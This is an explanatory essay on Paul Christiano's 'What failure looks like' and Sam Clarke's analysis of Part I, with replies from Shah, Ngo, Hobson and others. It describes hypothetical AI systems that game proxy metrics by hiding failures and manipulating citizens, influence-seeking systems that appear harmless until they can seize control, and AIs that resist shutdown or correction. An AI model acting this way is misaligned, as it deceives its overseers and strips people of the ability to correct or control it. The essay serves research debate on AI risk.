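# Sam Clarke's reading of Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like"

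## Christiano's two scenarios and the question Clarke asked

In March 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*, a short essay describing two ways people could lose control of their future to artificial intelligence. In Part I, AI systems that pursue easily measured goals gradually displace human intentions. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence behave well until they no longer need to. Eighteen months later, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Sam Clarke (2020) took up Part I and asked why people could not change course once they saw things going wrong.

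After a doctorate in learning theory, Christiano joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him. His essay was a reaction to the stock image of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. He thought failure would probably look different. He also said that none of his concerns were new.

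Christiano assumes that researchers have not solved intent alignment, that companies and governments have put AI to work across society anyway, and that progress is not extremely sudden. He had explained intent alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), where an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns motive, not competence. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if the assistant was trying to do what the employer wanted. The systems in his 2019 essay are very good at their work, but what they are trying to do is not quite what anyone wanted. He thought that faster progress would make the problems worse, and that in the extreme case much the same thing would happen inside a single AI lab, before broad deployment.

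### Part I: getting what you measure

Christiano begins with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different kinds of persuasion and do more of what works. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants has to understand the question, because there is no quick result to learn from. Trial and error is a powerful method only when results can be measured quickly.

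The same split appears in policing, one of Christiano's own examples, where reducing reported crime is a different goal from preventing crime. A police department can count reports every week. Suppose it tries many tactics and keeps the ones after which the count falls. Some of those tactics will have prevented crimes, but others will have made victims less likely to come forward. Reported crime is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the department needs some understanding of why the count fell to tell the good tactics from the bad ones.

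All of this can happen without AI, and Clarke gives the example of CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime rates and police activity. Its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Clarke says CompStat made cities much safer at first, but officers then began to under-report and misreport crime on a wide scale. In one year in New York, the reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers told interviewers that the fall was closer to 40%. Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they are useful for illustrating the pattern but less reliable as a measure of its size.

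Machine learning widens the gap because much of it is large-scale trial and error. In the comments under his essay, Christiano said that by "ML" he largely meant technologies that "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", or that consider many options and take the one with the best predicted result. Such a system can search through far more policing tactics than any police chief could, including ones no chief would think of. Institutions already favor goals they can measure, and machine learning strengthens that tendency. People's own reasoning about the future they want becomes weaker relative to these methods and has less influence on what happens.

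At first, improving the proxy also advances the real goal, but eventually it doesn't. Christiano expects AI in law enforcement to reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, and eventually to do so by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating or coercing citizens. Clarke suggests that even a modest system could begin to behave this way. A police AI given the task of minimising complaints by the end of the day, for example, might offer better protection to people who file none. Christiano describes similar failures in business, investment and legislation. Companies' profits come to depend on manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, advisers persuade investors that their money is having an effect when it isn't, and laws look good because people have lost the ability to perceive the problems.

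Christiano thinks that for a while people would notice such problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst tricks. Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, imagined an AI that lowers reported crime by making the report form longer. He thought people would quickly see through that, and that the system would need many rounds of patching before it found a method nobody spotted. He therefore thought the damage would stay moderate, no worse than that of modern capitalism.

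Christiano worries about a later stage, when the whole system has grown so complex that people can't tell unaided whether the police AI is honest. They then need trial and error for that job too. Suppose a city trains a second AI to audit the first. The auditor needs a score to optimize, perhaps the public's confidence in the audit, but that score is also a proxy, so the original problem recurs. Eventually, Christiano writes in *What failure looks like*, large attempts at repair meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals."

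Politics offers little help in this story. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Populist movements sense the problem and push for reform, but their efforts are misdirected. A state that really slows things down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion is split, because people do get richer for a while and the new forces don't look so different from ordinary corporate lobbying. When Filan later asked why people could not take the work back from AI, Christiano first asked whom they would delegate to instead. He compared humans to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and can't work out whom to hold accountable. In Part I, which Christiano describes as "going out with a whimper", human values end up as one force among many, and not an especially strong one.

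### Part II: systems that seek influence

Part II starts from the fact that training searches through an enormous number of policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation, and keeps those that score well. If one of these policies understands the world in detail and seeks influence for itself, it will also score well, because a good score is how it gets deployed and trusted. So the designers cannot use the score to tell such a policy from one that does what they intended.

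Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He was worried because many different goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies in small steps, so a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still found it "very plausible" that influence-seekers would appear by default.

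Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power, so early on an influence-seeking system makes itself useful and looks harmless. Occasionally one fails visibly. For example, a law enforcement system might suddenly seize resources and resist being decommissioned. Christiano saw no clear line between such failures and those in Part I, since from outside it can be hard to tell whether a proxy has broken down or the system was never pursuing it. People who deal promptly with small failures may also never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

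At some point society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, an influence-seeker gains more by seizing control after such a failure than by continuing to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off the first failures, which make the shock worse and push more systems into conditions unlike those they were trained in. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. After a news article gave "influence" too mild a meaning, he clarified in the comments that he meant control of armed force as much as persuasion.

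Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted this ending in a comment on the essay. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He compared the scenario to every national leader launching a coup at once, which the world might not recover from but which nobody thinks likely. Wei Dai, another forum regular, replied that such failures need no strong coordination, and pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords in the same period. Ngo granted that AI systems would probably come to benefit from a joint failure at some point, but he remained quite uncertain.

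### Early doubts about Part I

Readers also had doubts about Part I, mostly about why the problem it describes would last. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default, since people could use better AI to improve their own reasoning. Tobias Baumann thought the bias towards measurable goals was a limitation of current machine learning, not of advanced AI in general. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this bias, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. He suspected that overcoming the limitation would, in some real sense, mean solving alignment.

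Carl Shulman made a more fundamental objection, that the halfway world of Part I was unstable. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse things like click-maximising manipulation, and that if they had lost the power to reverse such things, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano had conceded that Part I was "misleading" in one respect, because change could be so fast by then that an onlooker would see the slow drift only briefly before an AI takeover, perhaps a year or so later. He had focused on the drift because he thought it was the last period in which people could still have acted.

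The fullest critique came on 27 December 2019 from a pseudonymous forum member, Grue_Slinky, who argued that history offers little precedent for Part I, that there was not much evidence of it so far, and that Christiano had given no reason to single out measurability when machine learning's abilities might be uneven in many other ways.

For the first of these, Grue_Slinky told a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for many optimisation problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after a few more rounds he went back to common sense. People apply a new method too widely, notice where it fails, and stop, so why should machine learning be different?

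The question is good, but the story depends on Dantzig being able to check the program's advice independently, by looking at the menu. In Christiano's policing case, the people who might object learn about crime largely from the figures that the system is improving. Dantzig was also free to ignore the advice, whereas the systems in Part I take actions themselves. One reader replied to Grue_Slinky that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and nothing in history matches that. This reply also weakens the objection that evidence is missing, because AI's economic role in 2019 was still tiny, but it does not show that people would fail to stop in time.

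### Clarke's post

Clarke's post appeared on 20 September 2020. According to CSER's profile *Sam Clarke*, Clarke has a background in computer science and philosophy, and worked on the main sources of risk from advanced AI at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence before becoming Strategy Manager at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Clarke spent about 70 focused hours on the post, mostly during a summer research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and talked to about ten people while working on it. Its stated level of confidence is "My Best Guess".

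The post covers only Part I, which Clarke chose because it seemed more confusing and nebulous than Part II. Shah at first thought "part 1" meant the post was the first in a series, and held back his newsletter's summary partly because he was waiting for the rest.

Clarke restates Part I in five steps:

1. In today's world it is easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure.
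2. Machine learning is especially good at the easy-to-measure kind, as long as nobody has a satisfactory solution to intent alignment.
3. People will try to make use of this by designing proxies for what they care about and deploying AI systems across society to optimise for them, in law enforcement, legislation and the market.
4. They will give these systems more and more influence, until the systems running law enforcement, for instance, may be making all the decisions.
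5. Eventually the proxies come apart from the real goals, but by then humanity cannot take the influence back, and it has permanently lost some of its ability to steer.

The argument depends most on its last step, where Clarke found Christiano's essay thin. In Part I the AI systems do not directly cause human extinction, so for the scenario to be an existential risk in itself, it must permanently cost humanity most of its potential in some other way. Clarke uses the term "lock-in" for humanity getting permanently stuck on a bad path. Suppose a city's police AI has hidden crime for ten years. The harm is limited to those ten years if the city can still switch the system off and train officers again, but it is far greater if the city can't and the same is true of courts, companies and parliaments everywhere. Christiano had said that repairs would fail, but not how likely they were to keep failing,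 especially over very long periods.

Clarke allowed that Part I might matter even without lock-in, by making other dangers worse. For example, in a pandemic, a health AI that minimises short-term deaths might recommend a complete lockdown, and the slower, harder-to-measure damage to mental health and prosperity might cause more deaths in the end. Clarke left that possibility for future work.

The other gap concerned how bad the locked-in world would be. Readers had pictured quite different outcomes, and Clarke set out four. People might slowly die out, as insects do in a world that humans run. They might live without disease or ageing but also without freedom or understanding, absorbed in addictive virtual realities. They might be better off than today but have only a small say in what happens to the resources of the wider universe. Or the proxies, corrected along the way, might capture much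 of what people value. Clarke thought Christiano had something like the third in mind and could not see why it was the most likely. The post offers only rough thoughts on this question, and most of it is about five mechanisms by which lock-in could happen.

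## The five mechanisms of lock-in and the historical cases

Three of Clarke's mechanisms (short-term incentives, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity) explain why people would keep handing work to AI systems even after some had seen where this was leading. These mechanisms only delay a correction, so Clarke needs two more, dependency and opposition, to explain why it would never come.

### How the mechanisms work

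A company needs profits this year and a government needs to win the next election, and AI that optimises a proxy helps with both. Suppose ten firms would all be better off in the long run if none used a certain system. A firm that gives it up alone loses customers to the other nine, so all ten keep it, even if their managers understand the problem. This is a collective action problem. Clarke's example is the predictive software that some American police departments use. Clarke says it is biased against people of colour, and nobody knows how to make it pursue fairness, which is hard to measure. But it costs less than hiring staff to think about fairness, and a police chief who drops it risks a rise in reported crime and a stalled career.

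A law could solve this kind of problem, because it would bind all ten firms at once. Clarke doubts that such laws would pass, citing regulatory capture. The people who profit from the AI systems can afford to lobby against limits on them. Clarke says that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were trying to bring in new rules. We can't infer from that figure how much the lobbying changed.

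Ambiguity makes agreement even harder. For a while people really are better off, and those who want to carry on can point to numbers that show it, while those who object may have only a vague sense that the world could be better. Clarke compares this to the argument over whether capitalism is good in the long run, which depends on whether growth produces better technology quickly enough to make up for the damage it does.

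To illustrate dependency, Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would eventually make humanity's future worse. People would look for changes to the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but people would be unlikely to switch the power off. Doing so would destabilise society and raise the risk of conflict, so even those who believed the research might hesitate. Dependence on AI also involves deskilling. If machines do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, there is little reason to pay for medical and law schools, and after a generation few people could take the work back.

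Clarke's summary counts dependency among the mechanisms that make lock-in permanent. But Clarke then introduces opposition by asking whether people would eventually make a proper attempt to fix things, even if it meant retraining and some disorder. Training a new generation of doctors would take decades, which is a long time but not permanent. So the claim that lock-in is permanent, and not just very long, rests mostly on opposition.

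In its mild form, opposition is ambiguity taken further. Healthcare statistics, GDP and reported life satisfaction would look excellent, because the AI systems are optimising them. As the systems got better at persuasion, they could also change what people notice and want. Clarke borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that algorithms trained to maximise clicks push users towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. Russell argues from incentives and gives no measurements. In the stronger form, AI systems resist attempts to switch them off or change their goals. Switching off a police AI would probably lower people's reported sense of security, at least at first, so a system optimising that number would score better by preventing the shutdown.

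How much a system could do depends on how general it is. Clarke contrasts general AI with "CAIS-type scenarios" (comprehensive AI services), in which society uses many narrow systems for limited tasks. A police AI that only has to minimise complaints by the end of the day would not run a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is useless, because the campaign would reduce complaints only after the deadline. A more general system with a longer horizon could run that campaign. It could also split an opposition movement by drawing its members' attention to different issues, weaken the movement's leaders, or cut funding for research on AI that pursues hard-to-measure goals. Clarke thinks humanity's prospects are better with narrow systems, but whether Part I requires general AI is still disputed.

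### The colonisation of New Zealand

All this shows that lock-in is possible. Clarke looks to history to judge whether it is plausible, and thinks the colonisation of New Zealand is a fairly close analogy to Part I. In 1769 the Māori were the only people in the country. By 1872 the British, whose values were different, had gradually gained a great deal of influence over its future.

In Clarke's account, the British bought land with guns and metal tools. Each tribe gained by trading, because a tribe without guns was vulnerable to neighbours who had them, but together the tribes gave away the land their power depended on. The arms race certainly happened. According to NZHistory, the government's history site, the northern leader Hongi Hika acquired 300 muskets in 1821 and over the next few years led huge armies against other tribes. Soon all the tribes were trading for muskets. Between 1818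 and the early 1830s the fighting killed thousands of people, perhaps more than 18,000, in a population of about 100,000. But Angela Ballara argues that the wars were about custom and old grievances and would have happened without muskets, and both she and James Belich give more weight to the potato, which fed the war parties.

But tribes usually paid for muskets with goods rather than land. Around 1820 one musket could cost 200 baskets of potatoes, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, and tribes changed their economies to produce enough potatoes, flax, pigs and timber for the traders. The biggest land sales came a generation later, for cash. The musket trade and the land sales are still connected, because the wars drove thousands of people from their homes. NZHistory explains that this made it unclear who owned what land and opened large areas to settlers.

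The land sales are a better example of the collective action problem than the guns. In 1847 the Crown bought a large area belonging to Ngāi Tahu, a South Island tribe, from a rival tribe, Ngāti Toa. Ngāi Tahu's *Kemp's Deed, 1848* (2017) explains that the tribe's chiefs then felt compelled to sell to the Crown the following year to confirm their authority over their remaining land. In a later sale, officials told the owners that the payment would go to other people if they refused. A tribe that held out alone could lose both the land and the money. Several tribes did try to act together, and in 1858 they installed the first Māori king. According to NZHistory's *musket wars* page, his movement aimed to unite the tribes and protect land from further sales.

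Clarke writes that in 1848 the British bought over 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. The Ngāi Tahu chiefs signed the sale that June, for £2,000. Te Karaka's *Whāia te ara o te Kareao* (2025) puts the price at NZ$303,822 today, and inflation since Clarke wrote explains part of the difference. Clarke's percentage is at the top of the range of estimates. Ngāi Tahu gives 13,551,400 acres, about 20% of the country, while *The Ngāi Tahu claim*, in the national encyclopedia Te Ara, gives 20 million acres, or about 30%. The Crown understood that it was buying the larger area, according to Christchurch Art Gallery, and the boundaries were so poorly defined that people have argued about them ever since.

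Clarke leaves out another reason for the low price. According to England's *Land sold for under 0.1 p.c. of asking price*, a report from a hearing on the claim, the tribe first asked for £5 million. The tribe accepted £2,000 only because the Crown promised that it could keep the land it wanted and its rights to natural food. The Crown then set aside just 6,359 acres.

As evidence of genuine ambiguity, Clarke notes that early contact was mostly peaceful, that trade at first made the Māori better off, and that around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, knowing it would bring more settlers. The number is right, but not all the chiefs knew what they were agreeing to. The British took the treaty as grounds to declare sovereignty over the country, but *The Musket Wars and the New Zealand Wars*, from the Army Museum, points out that the Māori text did not give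 them this. The gains from trade were also uneven, since captives from the wars grew many of the potatoes traded for guns. Clarke's mechanism concerns honest disagreement about whether a change is good, whereas much of the ambiguity in New Zealand came from one side not knowing what the other had written down. Ngāi Tahu, for example, did not learn the full contents of the 1848 deed for 31 years.

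Opposition came once the British no longer needed Māori goodwill. Clarke lists broken agreements about how purchased land would be used, the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, under which the government confiscated land, and the wars over land and sovereignty. But the Crown had used pressure to buy land from early on. In 1849 its commissioner, Walter Mantell, told the owners of one harbour that they would lose any claim to reserves if they refused to sell. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims that the Crown broke the treaty, accepted in 1991 that this had been a forced sale.

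Attempts to take back influence mostly failed. A Ngāi Tahu leader made the first formal complaint in 1849. Thirty years later a royal commission found that the tribe should have received larger reserves, but nothing happened and the commission lost its funding. By 1900, Te Karaka says, 90% of the tribe's members were effectively landless. A full settlement came only in 1998. This fits Clarke's pattern well, but the Māori won something back because the state that had taken their land also had courts and a parliament where they could press a claim. People may have nothing comparable against a mass of AI systems.

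### Climate change and farming

In the case of climate change, incentives, capture and ambiguity delayed a response until some of the damage was irreversible. A power company that gives up fossil fuels on its own loses business to rivals that keep burning them, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did not change that enough. Clarke reports that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 lobbying to weaken EU climate laws. Clarke dates the scientific consensus on human causes to the 1990s, which is about right, as the UN's climate panel first found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995. But Clarke points out that physics causes the lock-in here, because carbon dioxide stays in the air without anyone working to keep it there. Clarke doesn't list dependency, but it arguably played a part too, since no country could give up fossil fuels in a year.

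Farming is Clarke's example of incentives combined with dependency. Early farmers probably suffered more epidemics and physical strain than hunter-gatherers, and perhaps had a poorer diet, although Clarke notes that the evidence on diet is disputed. But farming communities grew larger and could push foragers off their land, so each community had to take up farming or risk destruction. After some generations a community could not go back, because it had too many people to feed by foraging and had probably forgotten some of the skills. This is good evidence that a change can persist for thousands of years even though it makes most people's lives worse. It is weaker evidence of permanent loss, because farming also led to large settled societies and their benefits, such as modern medicine.

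### Why AI could be worse

Clarke thinks most of these forces would be stronger with AI. Misinformation could add to the ambiguity even if it fooled nobody, by distracting the people trying to work out what is wrong. Recommendation algorithms may also be sorting people into groups that rarely hear each other's best arguments. If two such groups disagreed about whether AI judges were serving justice, they would struggle to agree on a ban.

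Dependency could go further than ever before. People lost some skills in the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but human workers were still necessary at most stages of production. In Part I, the economy can run without most of them. Workers who can strike or quit have some power to stop a process they dislike, and they would lose it.

Rapid AI progress could make these problems easier or harder to deal with. Christiano once said he expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, which would leave less time to notice a problem and respond. But slow problems are easy to ignore. If climate change had shown its effects within a few years, governments would probably have done more about it. Clarke worries that if AI moves too fast, the first serious warning will already be fatal, and that if it moves too slowly, the warnings will never come or nobody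 will heed them. Clarke is very uncertain about the balance but leans towards thinking speed is bad, since institutions respond slowly even when they are alarmed. Researchers could help by describing in advance what early warnings would look like, so that people recognise them.

### A counterexample: the ozone layer

Clarke calls this evidence "far from decisive". One reason is that something bad did become entrenched in all three cases, so they can't show how often the mechanisms fail to have that effect. Clarke suggested that future work look for cases in which the mechanisms did not play out. One candidate is the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, which Clarke doesn't discuss. It is added here to test the argument.

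In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every mechanism that delays action was present. A country that banned CFCs on its own would bear the cost while the rest of the world shared the benefit. The industry, led by DuPont, lobbied against regulation, and for about a decade it could point to real scientific uncertainty. Society also depended on CFCs to some extent, because people would not give up refrigeration. Yet in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production. Later amendments turned the limits into a phase-out. Every country eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica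 to recover around the 2060s.

Several things made this possible. There were few producers, and substitutes were within reach, so DuPont could expect to sell the replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join rather than free-ride. Scientists could also measure ozone with instruments that the chemical companies did not control.

Incentives, capture and ambiguity can therefore delay a response for years without preventing it, so Clarke's argument has to rely more on dependency and opposition. Part I also lacks two of the things that saved the ozone layer. The substitute for an AI that pursues proxies would be one that pursues what people really want, and Part I assumes that nobody knows how to build it. Independent measurement is in doubt if AI systems produce or influence most of the figures people would use to check on them. Neither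 gap is certain to last. A city that kept a few human inspectors or a crime survey untouched by AI would be in a much better position to check on its AI systems.

### How bad the locked-in world would be

Lock-in would matter much less if the locked-in world were a good one. Clarke's four possible end states range from slow extinction to a world in which corrected proxies capture much of what people value. People are better off than today in two of them, but Clarke still counts both as losses because humanity would fail to use most of the universe's resources. In the case where humanity is one influence among many, perhaps 99% of those resources would be lost to it.

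Donald Hobson, replying to Clarke, thought the better worlds would not last. He argued that a world with people in it is a very particular arrangement, and that almost any easily measured goal, pursued hard enough, leads to a world with no place for them. He accepted that things might go wrong for decades before that.

Clarke tries to narrow the range by looking at institutions that already pursue proxies, and suggests that CompStat, the police statistics system, may have done more harm than good. Reply All's *The Crime Machine, Part I* (2018) describes how Jack Maple, a New York transit officer, mapped subway crimes with coloured dots and later, as a senior police official, made commanders explain their numbers in front of their peers. By the end of 1995 felony crime was down 39%. But the pressure spread to measures of police activity, such as summonses. One officer recalled a shift when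 everyone had to write five, and a colleague gave one to a man standing outside a shop, for blocking pedestrian traffic.

Clarke's claim that reported crime fell 80% in one year is wrong. Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, give the official figure as a fall of 79.67% since 1990, so it took about two decades. Clarke's claim that officers put the real fall at around 40% remains unconfirmed. The paper's survey did not ask officers to estimate the real fall, although 58.2% of the retired officers who took part were not confident that major crime had fallen by 80%.

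There is good evidence that police manipulated crime reports. In a survey of 1,770 retired officers, 30.3% of those who left before CompStat knew personally of reports changed to make the numbers look better, compared with 55.5% of those who retired between 2002 and 2012. Some described officers recording a robbery as a larceny and an assault, which are lesser offences. Hospital records, which don't depend on officers' memories or on who chose to answer the survey, also support this. Emergency visits for assault rose by 90% between 1999 and 2006, while the police reported a substantial decline in assaults.

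Most likely, crime in New York fell a great deal and the statistics exaggerated the fall. The magazine City Journal has defended the fall as real, and murder counts support that view, because a murder is much harder to reclassify than a theft and the NYPD (2026) counted fewer murders in the first half of 2026 than in any first half on record. Clarke's suggestion that CompStat left cities less safe than they would otherwise have been is possible, but the evidence here doesn't establish it.

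Clarke's milder case is the pressure on academics to "publish or perish". Clarke says, without giving data, that it lowers the value of some research, but that much important work still gets done and nobody has an obviously better system. Research is easier to check than police crime records, because any specialist can read a weak paper and ignore it, while a robbery victim rarely learns how the police recorded the crime. In 2005 the head of the city's police corruption commission resigned after the department refused to show him its crime reports and the mayor did not overrule it.

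Clarke expects AI to be harder to check than human institutions, because the people in them have common sense, there are some checks and balances, and those who tamper with the figures tend to get caught. Rohin Shah replied that a machine learning system is easier to inspect than a human brain, so replacing individual workers wouldn't necessarily make things worse, and Clarke largely agreed. It would be a problem if a single system replaced a whole police department, since there would be no retired officers to survey.

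## Whether the scenario depends on AI that seeks power

Rohin Shah accepted most of Clarke's account of lock-in, but wrote in a comment under the post that two of the five mechanisms, dependency and opposition, captured the reasons he expected lock-in and that the other three mattered less. In its strong form, opposition means AI systems resisting correction. If permanent lock-in depends on such resistance, Part I may need much the same kind of AI as Part II, and it is less clear that Christiano described two different dangers.

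### The replies to Clarke's post

Shah thought that Part I was closer to AI replacing individual workers than to AI replacing whole institutions. He argued that by the time AI systems have replaced whole institutions, it is probably far too late for people to do anything, so the earlier stage is the one that matters. Clarke had imagined whole institutions being replaced and conceded that Shah's picture fitted Part I better, but doubted that an institution staffed by AI would stay as easy to understand. Human organisations are built around people who start at the bottom and earn trust as they learn, whereas an AI chief executive could copy its own parameters to the intern. If the best design for AI workers looks nothing like a human office, competition will favour that design even if outsiders can't understand it. Shah agreed, and said his own argument that such institutions would stay understandable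 was not very strong.

A commenter called Ofer thought replacing even one person could cause trouble. It is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because people can question the editor. Shah expected developers to train AI systems to communicate in natural language and behave in vaguely human ways. Ofer replied that those systems would have to compete with others optimised directly for profit or users' time.

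Shah also questioned the example of biased predictive policing. He compared a biased algorithm, with less crime at lower cost, to biased humans, with more crime at higher cost. He wasn't sure that someone with complete power, thinking about the long term, would choose the humans. Clarke granted this but added that choosing the algorithm now could entrench it, or set a precedent for using more capable systems later, when misaligned goals would do more harm.

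Vanessa Kosoy challenged Clarke's hope that society might rely on narrow systems. She argued that systems that plan far ahead on open-ended problems can greatly benefit anyone who wants economic, political or military gain. In her argument, each actor gains by deploying one, but together they bring about a disaster. This is Clarke's collective action problem, applied to the choice of what kind of AI to build. Companies have since put much effort into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which supports Kosoy's prediction about incentives. It doesn't show that such systems converge on "extremely malicious strategies", which she also predicted.

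Donald Hobson argued that almost any measurable goal, pursued without limit, leaves no place for people. He saw no sharp line between a law enforcement AI that funds education or reduces lead pollution and one that rewires human brains to make everyone obey. He also didn't expect a large number of flawed proxies to average out to something humane, because people design each proxy for the world as it is. A system built to produce good financial news on television might eventually seize a huge transmitter and broadcast the right signal to nobody. If such systems fought each other, the fighting could wipe out humanity. Hobson assumed that the systems have superhuman abilities and pursue their goals without limit. Such systems would seize resources, so his version of Part I does involve power-seeking.

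### Ngo's critique and Christiano's answers

In January 2021 Richard Ngo examined dangers that do not depend on AI systems being autonomous agents with general abilities. He counted Part I among them, as a "slow-rolling catastrophe" caused by competitive pressure to use narrow AI trained on easily measured goals. He thought this was an exceptional claim supported by little besides half of Christiano's essay and Clarke's post.

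Ngo began by arguing that people should expect any new technology to do more good than harm. Google search, for instance, mostly optimises for things that are easy to measure, yet it has greatly improved people's access to information. People should also expect that others will stop using a technology in ways that hurt them. Ngo admitted that this second expectation is less reliable, but argued that a catastrophe of unprecedented size should also create unprecedented support for stopping it.

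Ngo then challenged four premises. The first was that narrow systems could cause the failures Christiano describes. Ngo thought that if a law enforcement AI made a deliberate plan to stop surveys from revealing how much crime it had missed, and to overcome people's objections, it would no longer be a narrow system. A system general enough to do this should also be easier to train on vague goals, which weakens the reason to expect it to pursue a crude one. Ngo made a partial exception for emotional manipulation, since developers can collect a lot of data on it and human psychology changes slowly.

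The second premise was that institutions are under strong pressure to pursue measurable goals. Ngo thought that police forces, armies and bureaucracies barely respond to public opinion, that the biggest technology companies have enough cash to resist competition, and that governments already regulate finance and healthcare against much smaller risks. CompStat is evidence against his view of the police. New York officers altered crime reports under pressure that came from their own commanders and did not depend on scrutiny by voters.

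The third was that countries which slow down will fall behind. Ngo wrote that the United States did not seem very concerned about falling behind China. Christiano replied that this was one of American policymakers' main concerns, and he was probably right, since the US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Ngo also argued that military advantage would depend on a few pivotal technologies, which a country could develop without changing society as a whole, and the export controls don't settle whether he was right about that.

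The last concern was that the economy would become too complex to steer. Ngo expected automation to make the economy easier to understand, because planners could track more with better tools. He also saw no reason why millions of systems with different simple goals should all push in one direction, when their effects might mostly cancel out.

Christiano mainly answered that Ngo had misread him. He had not meant to say anything about narrow or non-agentic AI, and he was talking about agents if "agentic" covers anything that steers the future. Ngo asked whether Facebook's news feed steers the world towards political polarisation. Christiano replied that it doesn't in a meaningful sense, any more than a toaster steers the world towards toast. The news feed doesn't choose posts because they will polarise people in the long run, so making it better at its job would not make it better at polarising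 them.

Christiano also accepted that AI might benefit people enormously, but he worried that they could lose influence relative to automated systems with other goals. Suppose AI tools make people twice as good at steering the future, while those systems become a hundred times better at it. People are then more capable than before but have much less say in what happens. Ngo objected that someone could have made the same argument about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano saw a difference, because people can use physical power for any long-term goal they like, whereas automated reasoning may be much easier to apply to some goals than to others.

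This didn't answer Clarke's original question of why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. Ngo suggested that the systems might prevent it. Christiano answered that people might also keep failing because the problem was too hard or they started too late. He thought serious investment might begin only five to ten years before a "singularity", a period of explosive AI-driven growth. After that, attempts to replace the systems might fail, or everything might look fine to people because they had permanently lost the ability to perceive or affect the real world.

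Christiano added that the "whimper" of Part I might therefore end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised to fight back. He thought it fairly likely that they would not fight back if there was a catastrophe at all, and he called it an error to have left the later stage out of his essay. So on his account, people may lose control without a struggle if they never try to take it back, though they may meet resistance if they do. Ngo later added a note to his critique saying that he no longer fully endorsed the section on Part I.

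### Following instructions or earning high ratings

Once they had cleared up the misunderstanding, Ngo and Christiano disagreed mainly about how AI systems would generalise to situations their training did not cover. Nobody can run a ten-year policing project thousands of times to train an AI, so Ngo expected developers to train systems on many shorter tasks, from which the systems would learn a general habit of following instructions. This habit would not favour measurable goals, because an operator could tell the system to prevent crime and it would try to.

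But the same training could teach a system to do whatever its instructor would rate highly. The two habits produce the same behaviour as long as the instructor sees everything that matters, but differ when a system can earn a high rating by hiding a failure. Christiano thought both habits were natural results of training. Ngo thought the first habit had an advantage, because a system receives instructions directly, whereas early in training it may have no concept of a rating and is bad at fooling people. Christiano replied that models were already responding to quirks in how people evaluated them.

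Ngo also distinguished between feedback used for training and feedback used to judge whether a deployed system is doing a good job. Training feedback has to be cheap because so much of it is needed. Feedback on deployed systems can be expensive, and Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful ones. Another participant suggested that this feedback might cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. For example, a city might train its police AI on weekly complaint figures and judge it by a yearly household survey. By Ngo's reasoning, the AI would not have learned to game the survey because it had never trained on it.

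Christiano expected the gap to be smaller. Developers would look for training methods that produce systems which do well on the survey, and he thought they could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. If a system's training already covered tasks lasting from a second to a month, extending it to two years would be a fairly small step. He also thought the complaint figures and the survey were basically the same kind of thing, and that what people really want was entirely different from both. Ngo answered that trial and error over years is too slow to shape systems much, and that most design work relies on reasoning and quick tests.

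Ngo's argument works best if developers keep the survey separate from training. If they use it repeatedly to choose between systems, they will tend to keep the ones that look good on it, whatever the reason, which will make it less useful as a check. By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to Christiano's argument and had no strong opinion on which habit was more likely. Christiano wasn't sure they disagreed much. He said he often argued to pessimists that the chance of a good generalisation was at least 25% or 50% if people really tried, but was also happy to argue that it was at most 50% or 75%.

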